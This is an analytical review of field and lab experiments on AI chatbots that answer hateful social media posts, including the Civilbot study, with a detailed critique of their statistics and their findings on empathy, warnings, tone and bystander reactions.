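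A tailored reply can also go wrong in more ways than a generic reminder to think before posting, which is dull but fits almost any post. One person in the sample had posted, in capitals, that Joe Biden is a Nazi. Llama 3 replied that calling someone a Nazi without evidence is disrespectful to the millions who suffered under the real regime. The post was crude, but most definitions would not count it as hate speech because it attacked a politician rather than a group. Another reply warned of "potential legal repercussions" for calling the investor Bill Ackman a parasite. It seems unlikely that either reply made the poster regret the post.

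Bär and colleagues suggest that posters may have recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them, especially the empathetic ones. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, a report from the Bavarian digital research institute bidt, similarly warns that AI-written counterspeech may come across as impersonal or manipulative. Bär and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the posters what they thought of the replies' author, and it can't explain the similar drop in deletions after empathetic messages written by people.

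The closest field evidence on how people respond to a sender they know is a bot comes from *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), in which Reddit users received awards for ordinary posts and comments. Some awards came from an apparently human account and others from one whose message began "I'm a bot, beep boop". Recipients were less likely to write back to the bot. But when the bot praised their empathy, they did not post any less afterwards than people who received no award. They posted less only when the bot said they had won the award in a lottery. Praise for a pleasant comment is very different from a rebuke for a hateful one, so this is weak evidence that hateful posters would also be unaffected by a bot's empathetic reply.

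Llama 3 dates from April 2024, and today's models write considerably better. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, and saw no real difference in the replies. Better prose might still help, particularly if it sounds less like workplace training, but no published field experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer model. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that tailoring replies with Llama 3 brought no benefit on X in the summer of 2024, but the claim that generative AI makes hateful posters worse needs much stronger evidence.

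### Why empathy and warnings changed places

Hangartner and colleagues sent human-written replies in 2020–21 and found that empathetic ones raised deletion of hateful posts by 8.4 percentage points, while warnings had no significant effect. Bär and colleagues modelled their generic messages on that work, but in their experiment empathetic messages lowered deletion and a warning worked best.

The success of the warnings is easy to overstate. Generic warnings made no significant difference to deletion (p = 0.608), the outcome that empathy had improved in the earlier experiment. Later hateful posts did fall by 1.03 from 9.07, or about 11%, which is a lot for one message from a stranger. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20-week campaign on X in Nigeria, in which 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech were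 randomly assigned to receive videos from well-known Nigerians. Hate content fell by between 2.5% and 5.5%. The setting is very different, but the comparison suggests that the true effect of a generic warning is smaller than 11%, if there is one. Bär and colleagues also counted hateful posts without reporting how much people posted altogether, so the warned posters may just have written less.

Empathy's failure is harder to explain. Bär and colleagues doubt that their experiment was too small to detect a benefit, because it had more participants than earlier ones. But the participants were divided into five groups, and about 7% of people deleted their posts anyway, so a comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of more than about four percentage points. Bär and colleagues could well have missed an effect as large as the 3.6-point rise in deletion that Gennaro and colleagues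 found with perspective messages. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because their estimates show a fall in deletion. The figures for generic empathy are compatible with no effect or a fall of about five points, but hardly with a gain of 3.6.

Bär and colleagues favour the explanation that X has changed. They cite reports that it has become more hostile since Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, so posters may have less to fear from behaving badly. This would explain why replies in general work less well, but not why warnings did better than empathy. If posters now face fewer consequences, warnings about consequences ought to be the first replies to become less effective. Posters on X were also still deleting their posts, with about 7% doing so without any reply, compared with 5.1% in the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues.

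The wording probably matters at least as much. Hangartner and colleagues' empathetic replies used a single sentence to name the people the tweet had hurt. The generic messages on X were about 40 words on building a kinder world and choosing words that heal, and they named nobody. Llama 3's replies did name groups, but the published examples are short and mostly correct the poster. A remark that Muslims "are individuals with diverse views and experiences" is true, but it makes a point about evidence and doesn't mention anyone being hurt. In this report's terms, much of what Bär and colleagues call empathy has a cognitive intent.

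The two experiments also replied to different kinds of posters. The earlier one covered racist and xenophobic tweets. The later one's keywords included "nazi" and "parasite", which brought in people who were abusing politicians and financiers. Asking someone to consider a minority's feelings makes sense after a racial slur, but little sense after an insult to a billionaire.

None of this shows which explanation is right, and more than one could be. Neither experiment shows whether empathy or warnings work better in general, because each tested only a few sentences on the users of one platform at one time. Bilewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between empathy and appeals to norms on Reddit, which is another reason to doubt that one strategy is best everywhere. A volunteer or platform choosing a strategy would do well to test the exact wording first.

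### Effects on other readers

A reply that leaves the poster unmoved may still affect bystanders. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to answer Polish posts on X that were hateful towards Ukrainian refugees. GPT-4 received each post along with material from the most relevant of 23 news articles and other trusted sources, and just over half of the replies linked to one of them. The replies came from a disclosed bot, and a person approved each one before it was posted. Between 24 August and 19 September 2023, about a year before the experiment by Bär and colleagues, the researchers answered 753 posts and left another 729 unanswered. They then compared how many likes each post gained per new view, counting until six days after the last reply.

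Among original hateful posts that gained at least ten views, those the bot answered received 2.7 likes per hundred views, compared with 3.5 for those it didn't answer, a reduction of 23% (p = 0.027). Among those that gained at least 100 views, the reduction was 8% and not significant, so the clearest effect depended on including posts with fewer views. The researchers suggest that one reply gets lost among the many under a popular post. When the hateful post was itself a reply, the bot made no significant difference to likes.

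The two groups also seem to have differed. Among the original posts, a quarter of the unanswered ones gained more than 1,701 views, while a quarter of the answered ones gained more than 606. A single bot reply probably didn't make so much difference. Reviewers also held back replies that were off topic or contained invented facts, which removed those posts from the answered group while similar posts stayed in the unanswered group.

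Among posts with at least ten new views, those the bot answered drew many more replies per view from other users, about two and a half times as many for original posts. Whether this is a good result may depend on whether people were joining in with counterspeech or defending the poster. Podolak and colleagues did not sort the replies, though they suspect that many came from the poster or from people already following the discussion.

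Linking to a source attracted even more replies but did not reduce likes. This is one of the few pieces of field evidence on factual replies, but it is weak because GPT-4 added links when it had a relevant article rather than at random.

In *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues describe a randomised trial on X of replies to propaganda rather than hate speech. Several AI agents refine the instructions for each reply to make it more persuasive, moving and shareable, and the trial tracks likes, reposts and views. It was still running when they wrote their summary.

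### Private conversations with posters

A chatbot that posts only one public reply can't ask what the poster meant or answer his excuses. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested longer, private conversations with a chatbot that disclosed that it was a chatbot. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they wrote to Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed from seven forums. The comments included insults and threats as well as hate speech. About 12% of those invited, 893 people, agreed to take part. Some were randomly assigned to a control group that the chatbot never messaged.

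The first version of the chatbot, built on OpenAI's models, asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many justified themselves or found it condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" The researchers then changed the opening question to one about online conversations in general, or about something the person was not proud of having done online. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. However, only 9% of people accepted the new, gentler invitation, compared with 20% for the old one.

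None of the chatbot versions made a significant difference to any outcome. People assigned to a chatbot were no less toxic than the control group over the four weeks after the moderators removed the comment, and moderators were no less likely to remove another of their comments. Some participants did thank the chatbot, admit that they had been wrong or promise to do better, and the second version looks like a success from the transcripts alone.

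Foote and colleagues suggest that people may have told the chatbot what they thought was expected of them, or meant what they said but failed to act on it. They favour another explanation, that the people who had good conversations were rarely toxic in the first place and so had little room to improve. Users who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Yet participants who reflected on their behaviour during the conversation did not improve measurably more than those who didn't.

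## Civilbot: how bystanders judged a chatbot that answers hate speech

The field experiments on X and Reddit recorded what people did after a machine answered a hateful post, but rarely what they thought of the answer. Podolak and colleagues, for instance, could count the likes on a hateful post but couldn't ask readers why they had or hadn't liked it. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, instead showed 52 young people hateful posts on a mock forum, let them read a chatbot's replies, and asked them about each reply.

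### How the study worked

The posts came from an existing collection of biased answers on Zhihu. Qwen-Turbo, a language model from Alibaba, picked out answers that seemed to fit the researchers' definition of hate speech, and two of the researchers checked its choices. They kept 27 posts, which attacked people for their gender, race, region or occupation.

GPT-5 wrote Civilbot's replies in advance. It was prompted to make each reply exactly one short paragraph in Chinese, in one of eight styles that combined intent, tone and sentence form. Two researchers checked the replies and had GPT-5 rewrite any that strayed from the assigned style. For example, they rejected one that mixed a question with a statement by asking the poster to think of girls who want to be independent and then urging him to be understanding. Civilbot was therefore not a fully working chatbot, since it couldn't find hateful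 posts by itself or reply again if someone disagreed with it.

The researchers recruited participants through the messaging app WeChat and through referrals from other participants. They used a questionnaire to select active social media users who were interested in sensitive issues such as gender and race but rarely challenged, liked or shared hate speech. These are the people a reply might encourage to speak up. The group had 27 women and 25 men aged 18 to 27, with an average age of 20. All but one had reached university, and most used AI very often.

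Each participant chose eight questions from the list. The page for each question showed one to five neutral answers, followed by the hateful one. Before Civilbot's reply appeared, participants rated how confident they felt about responding to such hate speech and how much they wanted to join the discussion. Participants could then like the reply or write a comment, and they repeated the two ratings before leaving the page. They also rated whether the bot's reason was convincing, strong, believable and important, and whether they agreed with the reply overall. Each participant saw every style of reply once, in random order, and was interviewed after the last round.

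The forum looked like Zhihu but gave few clues about what other people thought. The researchers removed the like counts, gave everyone a blue avatar and replaced usernames with labels such as "User13". Civilbot's name carried a "platform" tag, which marked it as an official moderation bot.

Civilbot's Chinese name translates roughly as "Civil Robert", and many young Chinese readers already knew of a bot called Comment Robert. The social media site Weibo has run it since December 2023, and it comments on people's posts uninvited. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) includes some of its less successful replies. When a user wrote that a team leader was in heaven, the bot answered that its own family and colleagues were there too. According to Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, more than 390,000 people have joined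 a "Robert Victims Alliance" to share such exchanges. Wang and colleagues don't mention the Weibo bot, but it may have lowered some of their participants' expectations of a bot with nearly the same name.

### Credible, but not very persuasive

On average, participants gave the replies 3.33 out of 5 for credibility and 3.31 for overall agreement, but only 2.84 for the strength of their reasons. Convincingness and importance also scored lower than credibility and agreement. The researchers concluded that bystanders generally found Civilbot credible, which is accurate but a little generous, since the midpoint of a five-point scale is 3.

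The average agreement of 3.31 is also low for people who already opposed hate speech, so many of them probably had doubts about the reply itself.

A reason can be believable without being strong. For example, after a poster called Koreans stingy and arrogant, one reply was a reminder to readers not to generalise about all Koreans. Few people would dispute that, but it gives someone who shares the poster's opinion little reason to change their mind.

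In the interviews, participants often described Civilbot as a voice for the community's norms. One said that seeing it in a comment section full of racist remarks reassured them that "normal human values still exist". Others considered a chatbot more objective than an ordinary user, and a few felt that siding with it put them on the moral high ground. A short reply can succeed by making it clear that a remark is unacceptable, even if it doesn't prove the remark wrong.

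Some of this authority may have come from the "platform" tag rather than from the replier being a machine, since people know that a platform can delete posts and suspend accounts. Every reply came from the same official bot, so the study can't show whether an unofficial bot or a human moderator would have had the same authority.

One participant predicted that people wouldn't argue with a robot and that most would accept its verdict. This was wrong about at least some posters, who gave hostile answers to Foote and colleagues' chatbot on Reddit.

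Wang and colleagues list a dozen participants who found Civilbot's arguments formulaic, shallow or off topic. One said the bot ignored the question under discussion and "just gave a detached piece of advice". Another wanted it to work out why the poster held his view and answer that reasoning, instead of giving a reply that would fit any prejudiced remark. Several disliked its formal, machine-like phrasing, which they found distant or even ridiculous beside casual abuse. One noticed that it had misunderstood a post and rebutted something the poster hadn't meant.

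The researchers' prompt probably explains part of this. It gave GPT-5 the hateful post but, as published, had no place for the Zhihu question the post answered, so a reply could easily miss the point of the discussion. The prompt also limited each reply to one short paragraph, made up entirely of questions or entirely of statements, which left little room to examine a poster's motives. The low score for strength therefore partly reflects the format, and a newer model with the same instructions would have had the same problem.

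Some participants had a better experience. Several said they had learned about laws, theories or statistics from the replies, and one valued being able to follow the reasoning and reach their own conclusion. This helped them only if the information was correct, and Wang and colleagues describe checking whether each reply fitted its style, but not whether its facts were right.

At least one participant also appeared to change their mind. They admitted that they had believed a hateful comment about Koreans and felt angry at Koreans, until Civilbot's reply calmed them and gave them a kinder view. This participant had passed a screening for people who don't endorse hate, which suggests that readers can oppose hate speech in general and still believe a particular example. The questionnaire didn't measure participants' views of the group under attack, so it's unknown how often this happened.

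### Four ways to react to the bot

Participants' confidence and willingness to join the discussion rose only modestly after they read a reply. The interviews suggest this small average may combine larger increases and decreases that partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues describe four reactions, two to replies participants thought were good and two to replies they thought were poor.

A good reply could guide bystanders, mainly those who felt they didn't know enough to argue or were wary of trying. Civilbot's reminder not to generalise about Koreans led one participant to think of examples to use in their own reply. Another had felt that an attack on nurses was somebody else's concern, but after reading Civilbot's answer remembered how hard nurses had worked during the pandemic. Having an argument to use or a reason to care could make a person more likely to speak.

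A good reply from Civilbot could also take the place of a bystander's own. "I don't want to be the pioneer or opinion leader," said one participant, who preferred to like the bot's comment and hoped that thousands of others would do the same. This was an easy way to take sides for people who feared a quarrel. Some went further and wanted Civilbot to post their opinions for them. They pointed out that a bot doesn't get tired or upset, however many times the same prejudice comes up.

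Substitution is a failure if a platform wants more people to challenge hate speech, because the bot makes them feel less need to reply. Who answers matters less if the aim is that no prominent attack goes unanswered. A like is also more than silence, since other readers can see it. The problem may not be unique to bots, since Jia and Schumann's readers seemed more willing to ignore the thread after a person's educational reply, though that could have been chance.

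Some participants took a poor reply as a discouraging example. After Civilbot answered a post that called Asian Americans weak, one said, "AI knows this topic better than me, yet it performs poorly", and no longer knew what to do. The participant's high opinion of AI made its failure more discouraging. A clumsy reply from a stranger wouldn't necessarily have this effect, because a reader might assume that she could do better.

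Others wanted to improve on a poor reply. One participant wanted to comment because Civilbot's reply "missed the point, and I couldn't resist correcting it". Wang and colleagues suggest that the bot made this safer by going first, so that anyone who joined in was not objecting alone. Designing bots around this reaction would be unwise, because a weak reply might prompt a confident reader to write a good one but could also leave a hesitant reader thinking that the hateful poster had won.

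The researchers think that confidence determines how people react to a poor reply. Those who know the topic, write well or find the hateful post easy to refute step in, while less confident people take the bot's failure as a sign that the task is hard. This is plausible, and the researchers could have tested it at least roughly, because participants rated their own confidence before each reply and the reply's quality afterwards. But they don't report checking whether confident people became keener to take part after replies they rated badly. Without such an analysis, the four reactions are hard to disprove, because together they allow both good and bad replies to make people either more or less willing to speak.

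The same person can have both reactions. The participant whom Civilbot persuaded to care about nurses also didn't want to be a pioneer and preferred to leave a like. Both reactions could even happen at once, if a reply gives someone a reason to care and then saves them the trouble of saying so.

Evidence from Weibo shows that a bot's comment can prompt discussion on a real platform. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) summarises an analysis of more than 106,000 posts from January 2024. Posts that received a comment from Weibo's bot drew 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Relevant comments were more likely to attract a response, and the people who joined in often talked to each other rather than to the bot. One Civilbot participant hoped for a similar effect, with the bot's replies as a "starting point" for others.

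The comparison is limited because Weibo's bot mostly commented on everyday posts, and it takes less courage to congratulate a stranger than to confront a racist. If a bot's comment did have the same effect on a hateful post, the post would get more likes as well as more comments, which the platform is unlikely to want.

### When a bot should stay silent

Participants did not think that a bot should answer every hateful post, and they named three situations in which it should usually hold back.

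Bystanders were uneasy when Civilbot rebuked someone for a mild opinion. One said of such a reply, "It really felt like attacking someone". Another imagined having written the post without meaning much harm, and feeling wronged by a bot that assumed bad intentions. People who post out of ignorance or joke at their own expense may become more hostile if a platform's official account treats them as bigots.

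A language model and two people had checked that all 27 posts met the researchers' definition of hate speech, yet some participants still saw opinions rather than hate. A bot on a real platform that had to find its own targets among unchecked posts would run into this disagreement far more often.

At the other extreme, participants saw little point in replying to slurs or mass harassment. One dismissed the posters as clowns who weren't worth arguing with. Participants preferred the platform to remove such posts or suspend the account, and some wanted penalties for repeat offenders. The Council of Europe makes a similar distinction. But the participants were speaking as bystanders, and a person under attack might be glad of a public objection in the hours before a moderator deletes the post, even if it has no effect on the attacker.

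The third situation was a hateful post that hardly anyone would see. "Only high-attention hate speech needs to be countered," said one participant, because it already has influence. A reply to an obscure post might give it an audience, and participants also worried that a bot that answered everything would discourage people from replying themselves. Another participant wanted Civilbot to step in early, before a post could do damage. To satisfy both participants, a bot would have to predict which posts are about to spread. Wang and colleagues think that existing research on how online conversations turn hostile could help it do so. They also took up a participant's suggestion that the bot should explain why it was intervening in a particular thread.

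These suggestions are sensible, but the experiment did not test them. The mock forum showed no likes or view counts, so participants could not compare popular posts with obscure ones. Field evidence on visibility doesn't support them either, since Podolak and colleagues' bot seemed to make the least difference under popular posts. A bot might therefore do the most good on posts with a modest audience, where people will see both the attack and the reply.

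### Missing comparisons

Participants read no replies written by people, so the ratings can't show how Civilbot compares with human counterspeakers. A volunteer's reply might also have scored 2.84 for the strength of its reasons, since a short answer to a stranger's prejudice is hard to write. Participants who complained about machine-like phrasing knew that a machine had written every reply, and some might have found the same sentences natural under a person's name.

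The study also had no condition without a reply, which matters most for the small rise in confidence and willingness to take part. Participants answered the same two questions twice, a short time apart. Their answers might have changed even without a reply, as the shock of the hateful post wore off or as they thought more about it.

The small rise that Wang and colleagues found may be partly due to asking the same question twice. In their experiment, Jia and Schumann asked participants about their intentions twice, with nothing in between except a note that the answers were confidential and could be changed. Willingness to educate the attacker rose significantly (p = 0.001), and willingness to post something that agreed with him fell (p = 0.004). Both changes were also small.

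To find out, researchers could add rounds in which the hateful post goes unanswered and participants just fill in the second questionnaire. This would have taken little extra work in the original study. They could also add replies written by volunteers, half of them under Civilbot's name. That would need many more participants or longer sessions, which may be why the researchers didn't try it.

The sample also limits the results. The 52 participants were young people recruited through WeChat, mostly students who used AI constantly, and they don't represent Chinese internet users or people elsewhere. Older readers might be more impressed by an official bot, or more suspicious of it. The screening also excluded anyone who regularly liked or shared hate speech, which removed many of the readers whose opinions it might be most useful to change. Participants chose topics that interested them,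 so they may have judged vague answers more harshly than people who knew nothing about the subject would.

The setting probably affected what people did as well as what they said. A researcher was present throughout, because the interview drew on what each participant had done in the forum. One participant admitted keeping quiet because of the lack of privacy. The researchers tried to make up for this by asking in the interviews what people would have written, but the answers show intentions rather than actual behaviour. Politeness doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, since participants freely criticised the bot in front of the people who had built it.

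The forum recorded likes and comments, so the study went slightly beyond a questionnaire. But liking a post carried no social risk because no other user could see it, and no hateful poster was there to answer a comment. Participants who feared conflict on a real site had no such conflict to fear here, though they might still have worried about what the researcher thought.

Participants also read and judged the replies within about 45 minutes. That is long enough to learn whether a reply makes a good first impression, but too short to learn whether people tire of an official bot that replies to every argument, or whether the participant who came to feel that nurses deserved better spoke up the next time someone insulted nurses.

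## Intent, tone and sentence form compared in the Civilbot study

Civilbot's average scores combine eight styles of reply, which participants did not rate equally. Each participant read one reply in each style, so Wang and colleagues could compare reasons with appeals to feeling, friendly replies with sharp ones, and questions with statements. Participants fairly clearly preferred reasons to appeals to feeling. The findings on tone and sentence form are weaker, and the researchers' own statistics don't support some of their claims about tone.

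### Eight answers to one remark

The distinction between cognitive and affective intent draws on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in 1986 to explain how messages change attitudes. In this model, people who are willing and able to think about a message take the central route to persuasion, where the quality of its arguments matters most. People who are distracted or uninterested take the peripheral route and rely on cues that need little thought, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. The model predicts that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer and influence behaviour more.

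A cognitive reply suits the central route because it gives readers an argument to weigh. Affective replies fit the peripheral route less clearly, because sympathy for nurses may work as a simple cue but may also make someone think harder about how people treat nurses.

Wang and colleagues also counted warnings about consequences as cognitive. They left out appeals to identity and values, so the study can't show whether claiming common ground with the poster would have worked.

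Suppose someone writes that women can't drive. The remark is mild and false, and it is possible to answer it in all eight styles.

| Sentence form and tone | Cognitive intent | Affective intent |
|---|---|---|
| Question, positive | Have you ever looked up whether men or women have more fatal crashes? | Could you imagine reading this the night before your driving test? |
| Question, negative | If men are such wonderful drivers, why do they have most of the fatal crashes? | Aren't you embarrassed to be sneering at half the population? |
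| Statement, positive | A lot of people think so, but men actually have more fatal crashes. | Good luck to every woman learning to drive. Plenty of us are on your side. |
| Statement, negative | What a brilliant theory, apart from the crash figures, which are worse for men. | This is lazy, contemptible sexism. |

It is hard to denounce someone in a friendly way, so an affective reply with a positive tone will usually support the target of the hate speech, and one with a negative tone will usually attack the poster. If GPT-5 had the same difficulty, changing the tone of an affective reply also changed its content.

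The negative replies were not very hostile. Wang and colleagues changed the instruction "hostile" to "sharply critical or emotionally intense" because they didn't want GPT-5 to write toxic messages. They also put sarcasm and mockery under negative tone, so the study has no separate category for humour. Their framework counts commands and exclamations as alternatives to questions, but the prompt for non-questions allowed only declarative sentences, so the results on sentence form compare questions with plain statements.

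### Reasons scored higher than feelings

Wang and colleagues combined seven questionnaire items into three scores. Perceived quality is the average rating of how convincing and how strong the reply's reason was. Acceptance is the average rating of whether the reason was believable, whether it was important, and whether the participant agreed overall. Behavioural tendencies are the average change in confidence and willingness to join the discussion from before the reply to after it.

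The researchers then tested whether each feature affected each score. Each test gives an F-value, which is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. It is usually around 1 when a feature makes no difference, and larger values are harder to explain by chance.

| Feature | Perceived quality | Acceptance | Behavioural tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | F = 18.59, p < 0.001, f = 0.21 | F = 24.47, p < 0.001, f = 0.24 | F = 0.56, p = 0.453, f = 0.04 |
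| Sentence form | F = 9.10, p = 0.003, f = 0.15 | F = 5.19, p = 0.023, f = 0.11 | F = 0.01, p = 0.915, f < 0.01 |
| Tone | F = 2.66, p = 0.104, f = 0.08 | F = 0.31, p = 0.576, f = 0.03 | F = 1.66, p = 0.198, f = 0.06 |

Intent had the largest effects, and cognitive replies scored higher than affective ones on quality and acceptance. Sentence form had smaller effects on both scores. Neither intent nor sentence form significantly changed behavioural tendencies, and tone had no significant effect on any measure.

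The formula f²/(1 + f²) converts f into the share of variation in the ratings that a feature explains. For intent and perceived quality, f is 0.212 before rounding, so the share is 0.045/1.045 = 0.043, or about 4%. Intent explains about 6% of the variation in acceptance. Sentence form explains about 2% of the variation in quality and 1% in acceptance. Other factors, including who was rating, which post they had read and how well GPT-5 had done on that reply, account for the rest.

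By the usual benchmarks, the effects of intent are a little below medium and those of sentence form are small. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, advises against applying these labels strictly, especially when the same people give several ratings. He also describes a more intuitive measure, the chance that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from the other. By this measure, if the ratings follow a bell curve, a cognitive reply would get the higher acceptance score about 63% of the time. This preference is real but too small to make strategy "decisive", as Wang and colleagues call it in their conclusion.

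The questionnaire also favoured cognitive replies. Four of the five items behind the quality and acceptance scores are about the reply's reason. "Plenty of us are on your side" doesn't give a reason, so a participant could find it kind and appropriate and still rate it poorly. No item measured whether a reply was moving or would comfort the people under attack. The results show that replies written to give reasons were rated higher on their reasons, which is useful to know but not very surprising.

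The participants may also have been especially receptive to reasons. They were mostly university students with an interest in sensitive issues, and they read posts on topics they had chosen while a researcher was present. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, such people should pay close attention to arguments. Somebody casually scrolling through a comment section might respond more to a reply's warmth or its number of likes.

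*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), a user study of an AI writing aid, reports that earlier research often favours empathetic, constructive and non-hostile replies but has mixed findings on denunciation. Wang and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this, because their affective category combines empathy and denunciation. If participants liked the empathetic replies and disliked the denunciations, the category's average rating would be middling. The results also don't settle the disagreement between the field experiments on empathy, which measured what posters did rather than how bystanders rated a reply.

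In their discussion of sentence form, Wang and colleagues do not say whether questions or statements scored higher. They describe the potential of questions to encourage reflection, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that questions scored higher. The only clear evidence suggests that statements scored higher, because friendly affective questions scored below most other styles. But three other styles also used questions, and they may have scored high enough to offset this.

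### 416 ratings from 52 people

The 52 participants each rated eight replies, which makes 416 sets of ratings. Wang and colleagues planned their sample size for a repeated-measures analysis, which accounts for the same person rating all eight. Judging by their published numbers, however, they analysed the ratings as if 416 different people had each rated one reply.

The figures in the table are consistent with an analysis that treated 416 ratings as independent. In a comparison of two groups, F divided by f² equals the number of independent ratings minus two. For intent and perceived quality, 18.589 divided by 0.212² is about 414, and the same calculation for acceptance also gives about 414. The p-values fit as well. For sentence form and acceptance, F is 5.19, which with 416 independent ratings gives the p-value of 0.023 that the researchers report. An analysis based on 52 participants would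 give 0.027 for the same F.

That difference is trivial, but ignoring who gave each rating can also make F itself too large or too small. If the analysis treats the gap between harsh and generous raters as random noise, real differences between the replies become harder to detect. Lakens illustrates this with invented scores for two films. The difference between the films has a p-value of 0.022 if different people rated each film, but 0.001 if the same ten people rated both. By this reasoning, Wang and colleagues' tests were too cautious.

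The opposite error arises when people differ in what they prefer. Suppose half of all people prefer reasons and the other half prefer appeals to feeling. A sample that happens to include a few more people who prefer reasons will then show an overall preference for reasons, and because each person rates each kind of reply four times, the evidence for that preference will look stronger than it is. In *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) simulated this problem for neuroscience, where researchers often take several measurements from the same animal under different treatments. When the treatment's effect varied between animals and the analysis ignored this, the false positive rate rose from the intended 5% to as much as 20–50%.

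In the Civilbot study's interviews, some participants rejected emotional appeals outright, while others found some of them moving. Without the individual ratings, we cannot tell which error was larger.

The effects of intent would probably remain significant under a better analysis, since neither would lose significance unless the true uncertainty were more than twice what the researchers' method assumed. The effect of sentence form on perceived quality would remain significant if the uncertainty were up to about 50% larger than assumed. Its effect on acceptance would lose significance if the uncertainty were more than about 13% larger, so that result is much less secure.

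The Civilbot study had a small sample, but one of its strengths is that a single unusually good or bad reply can't have had much influence on the results. Its 27 posts and eight reply styles make 216 combinations, so on average only about two participants read a reply to the same post in the same style. By contrast, the field experiments on X and Twitter often depended on a handful of sentences.

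Wang and colleagues also compared every style with every other on all three scores, which takes 84 tests. They did pair each participant's ratings here, but they did not correct for the number of tests. Even if all the styles were equally good, about four of the 84 differences would be significant by chance. They call these comparisons exploratory and say readers should treat them as suggestive. The finding that friendly affective questions did poorly comes from these tests, though it has some independent support because those questions also received the fewest likes.

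### What a friendly tone did to reasons and feelings

Tone made no significant difference on average, but the effect of intent may have depended on it. Among the friendly replies, cognitive ones scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than affective ones on perceived quality (F = 24.20, f = 0.34). Among the negative replies, the gap was 0.2 standard deviations and not significant (F = 2.08, p = 0.151).

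A significant result and a non-significant one don't necessarily differ from each other. Wang and colleagues tested the difference directly, as an interaction, and found it significant for perceived quality (F = 4.76, p = 0.030) but not for acceptance (p = 0.301). The quality result would no longer be significant if the true uncertainty were about 9% larger than the analysis assumed, or after a correction for the six interactions they tested. The interaction for quality is an interesting possibility that needs another study.

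The researchers conclude that a friendly tone amplifies cognitive strategies and that designers should use it to get the most out of them. But the gap between friendly cognitive replies and friendly affective ones could be wide either because friendliness improved the cognitive replies or because it weakened the affective ones. The tests within each tone can't separate these explanations because they compare cognitive replies with affective ones, not friendly cognitive replies with sharp ones. The exploratory tests do make that second comparison, separately for questions and statements, but the researchers' discussion of them focuses on the styles that did worst.

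The published effect sizes leave two possibilities. On average, friendly and negative replies differed in perceived quality by about 0.16 standard deviations, but the researchers don't say which scored higher. If friendly replies did, friendliness improved cognitive replies by about 0.4 standard deviations and hardly affected affective ones. If negative replies did, friendliness hardly affected cognitive replies and made affective ones about 0.4 standard deviations worse. The low ratings for friendly affective questions make the second possibility plausible. In that case, it would be better to avoid friendly appeals to feeling, while factual replies could be friendly or sharp with little effect on their perceived quality.

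Participants gave reasons for expecting friendliness to help. One warned that if a reply sounds resentful, people may lack the patience to read it and assume "it's just venting". Others thought that a hostile Civilbot would seem to be expressing a personal opinion and lose its authority as a neutral voice. A friendly factual reply suggested to participants that the bot was open to further discussion. These explanations are plausible, but the ratings provide only weak evidence that tone affected readers.

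### Tone and the willingness to speak up

Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of tone on behavioural tendencies (p = 0.198), yet they write that tone shaped behaviour more than perception and that a positive tone increased participants' confidence and willingness to take part. The estimated effect on behavioural tendencies was smaller than the effect on perceived quality (f = 0.06 compared with 0.08), and they rightly treat the effect on quality as unproven. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that tone "might" influence behavioural tendencies.

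The stronger claim rests on a chart of average scores, in which friendly affective replies did relatively well on confidence and willingness. But participants were also relatively willing to join in after negative affective statements, one of the styles they rated worst. The researchers explain that result differently, suggesting that a bad reply provokes people to write a better one. Friendly affective questions were also rated poorly, so the same explanation would fit them equally well. The tones did not differ significantly, and with eight averages it is easy to find an explanation for each.

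Tone could still have a small effect. Even with 416 independent ratings, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.27 standard deviations, and its estimate for tone is roughly half that. Some combination of features might also affect behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested interactions only where a feature had a significant effect by itself, so they tested none for behavioural tendencies. Two features can matter in combination even if neither has an effect on average. For example, a sharp tone might encourage people to speak when the reply gives reasons but put them off when it denounces.

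The study gives designers no good reason to choose one style over another if they want more bystanders to speak up. Cognitive replies were rated higher than affective ones, but people who had just read a cognitive reply were no more confident or willing to speak up than people who had read an affective one.

### Solidarity from a machine

Participants judged affective replies partly by who was speaking. One dismissed Civilbot's "I stand with [group]" messages, saying the bot was "just typing words", but would have believed a real person who wrote the same thing. Others found such statements hollow or even absurd, and at least one disliked the bot calling itself "I".

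A person who publicly sides with a target of hate speech risks being attacked herself, and the target may hope that she will help again. Her words matter because she takes on that risk and that expectation. Civilbot risked nothing and had no way to help anyone later. Wang and colleagues describe its declarations as a kind of over-commitment and point out that language meant to bring the bot closer to readers instead reminded them that it was a machine.

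Even an automated account might sound sincere if it posted on a platform's behalf, "we have taken this down, and we will do the same next time", because a platform can remove a post or protect the person it attacks. Despite its official status, Civilbot could only express support, which is what a machine does least convincingly.

Emotional appeals sometimes worked. Participants responded well when a reply reminded them of nurses' sacrifices during the pandemic or appealed to shared values such as mutual respect. The participant who found the bot's solidarity meaningless also rated some affective replies highly, including one that brought to mind how the media had portrayed a group. These replies drew on the reader's own feelings, so they didn't depend on Civilbot having any.

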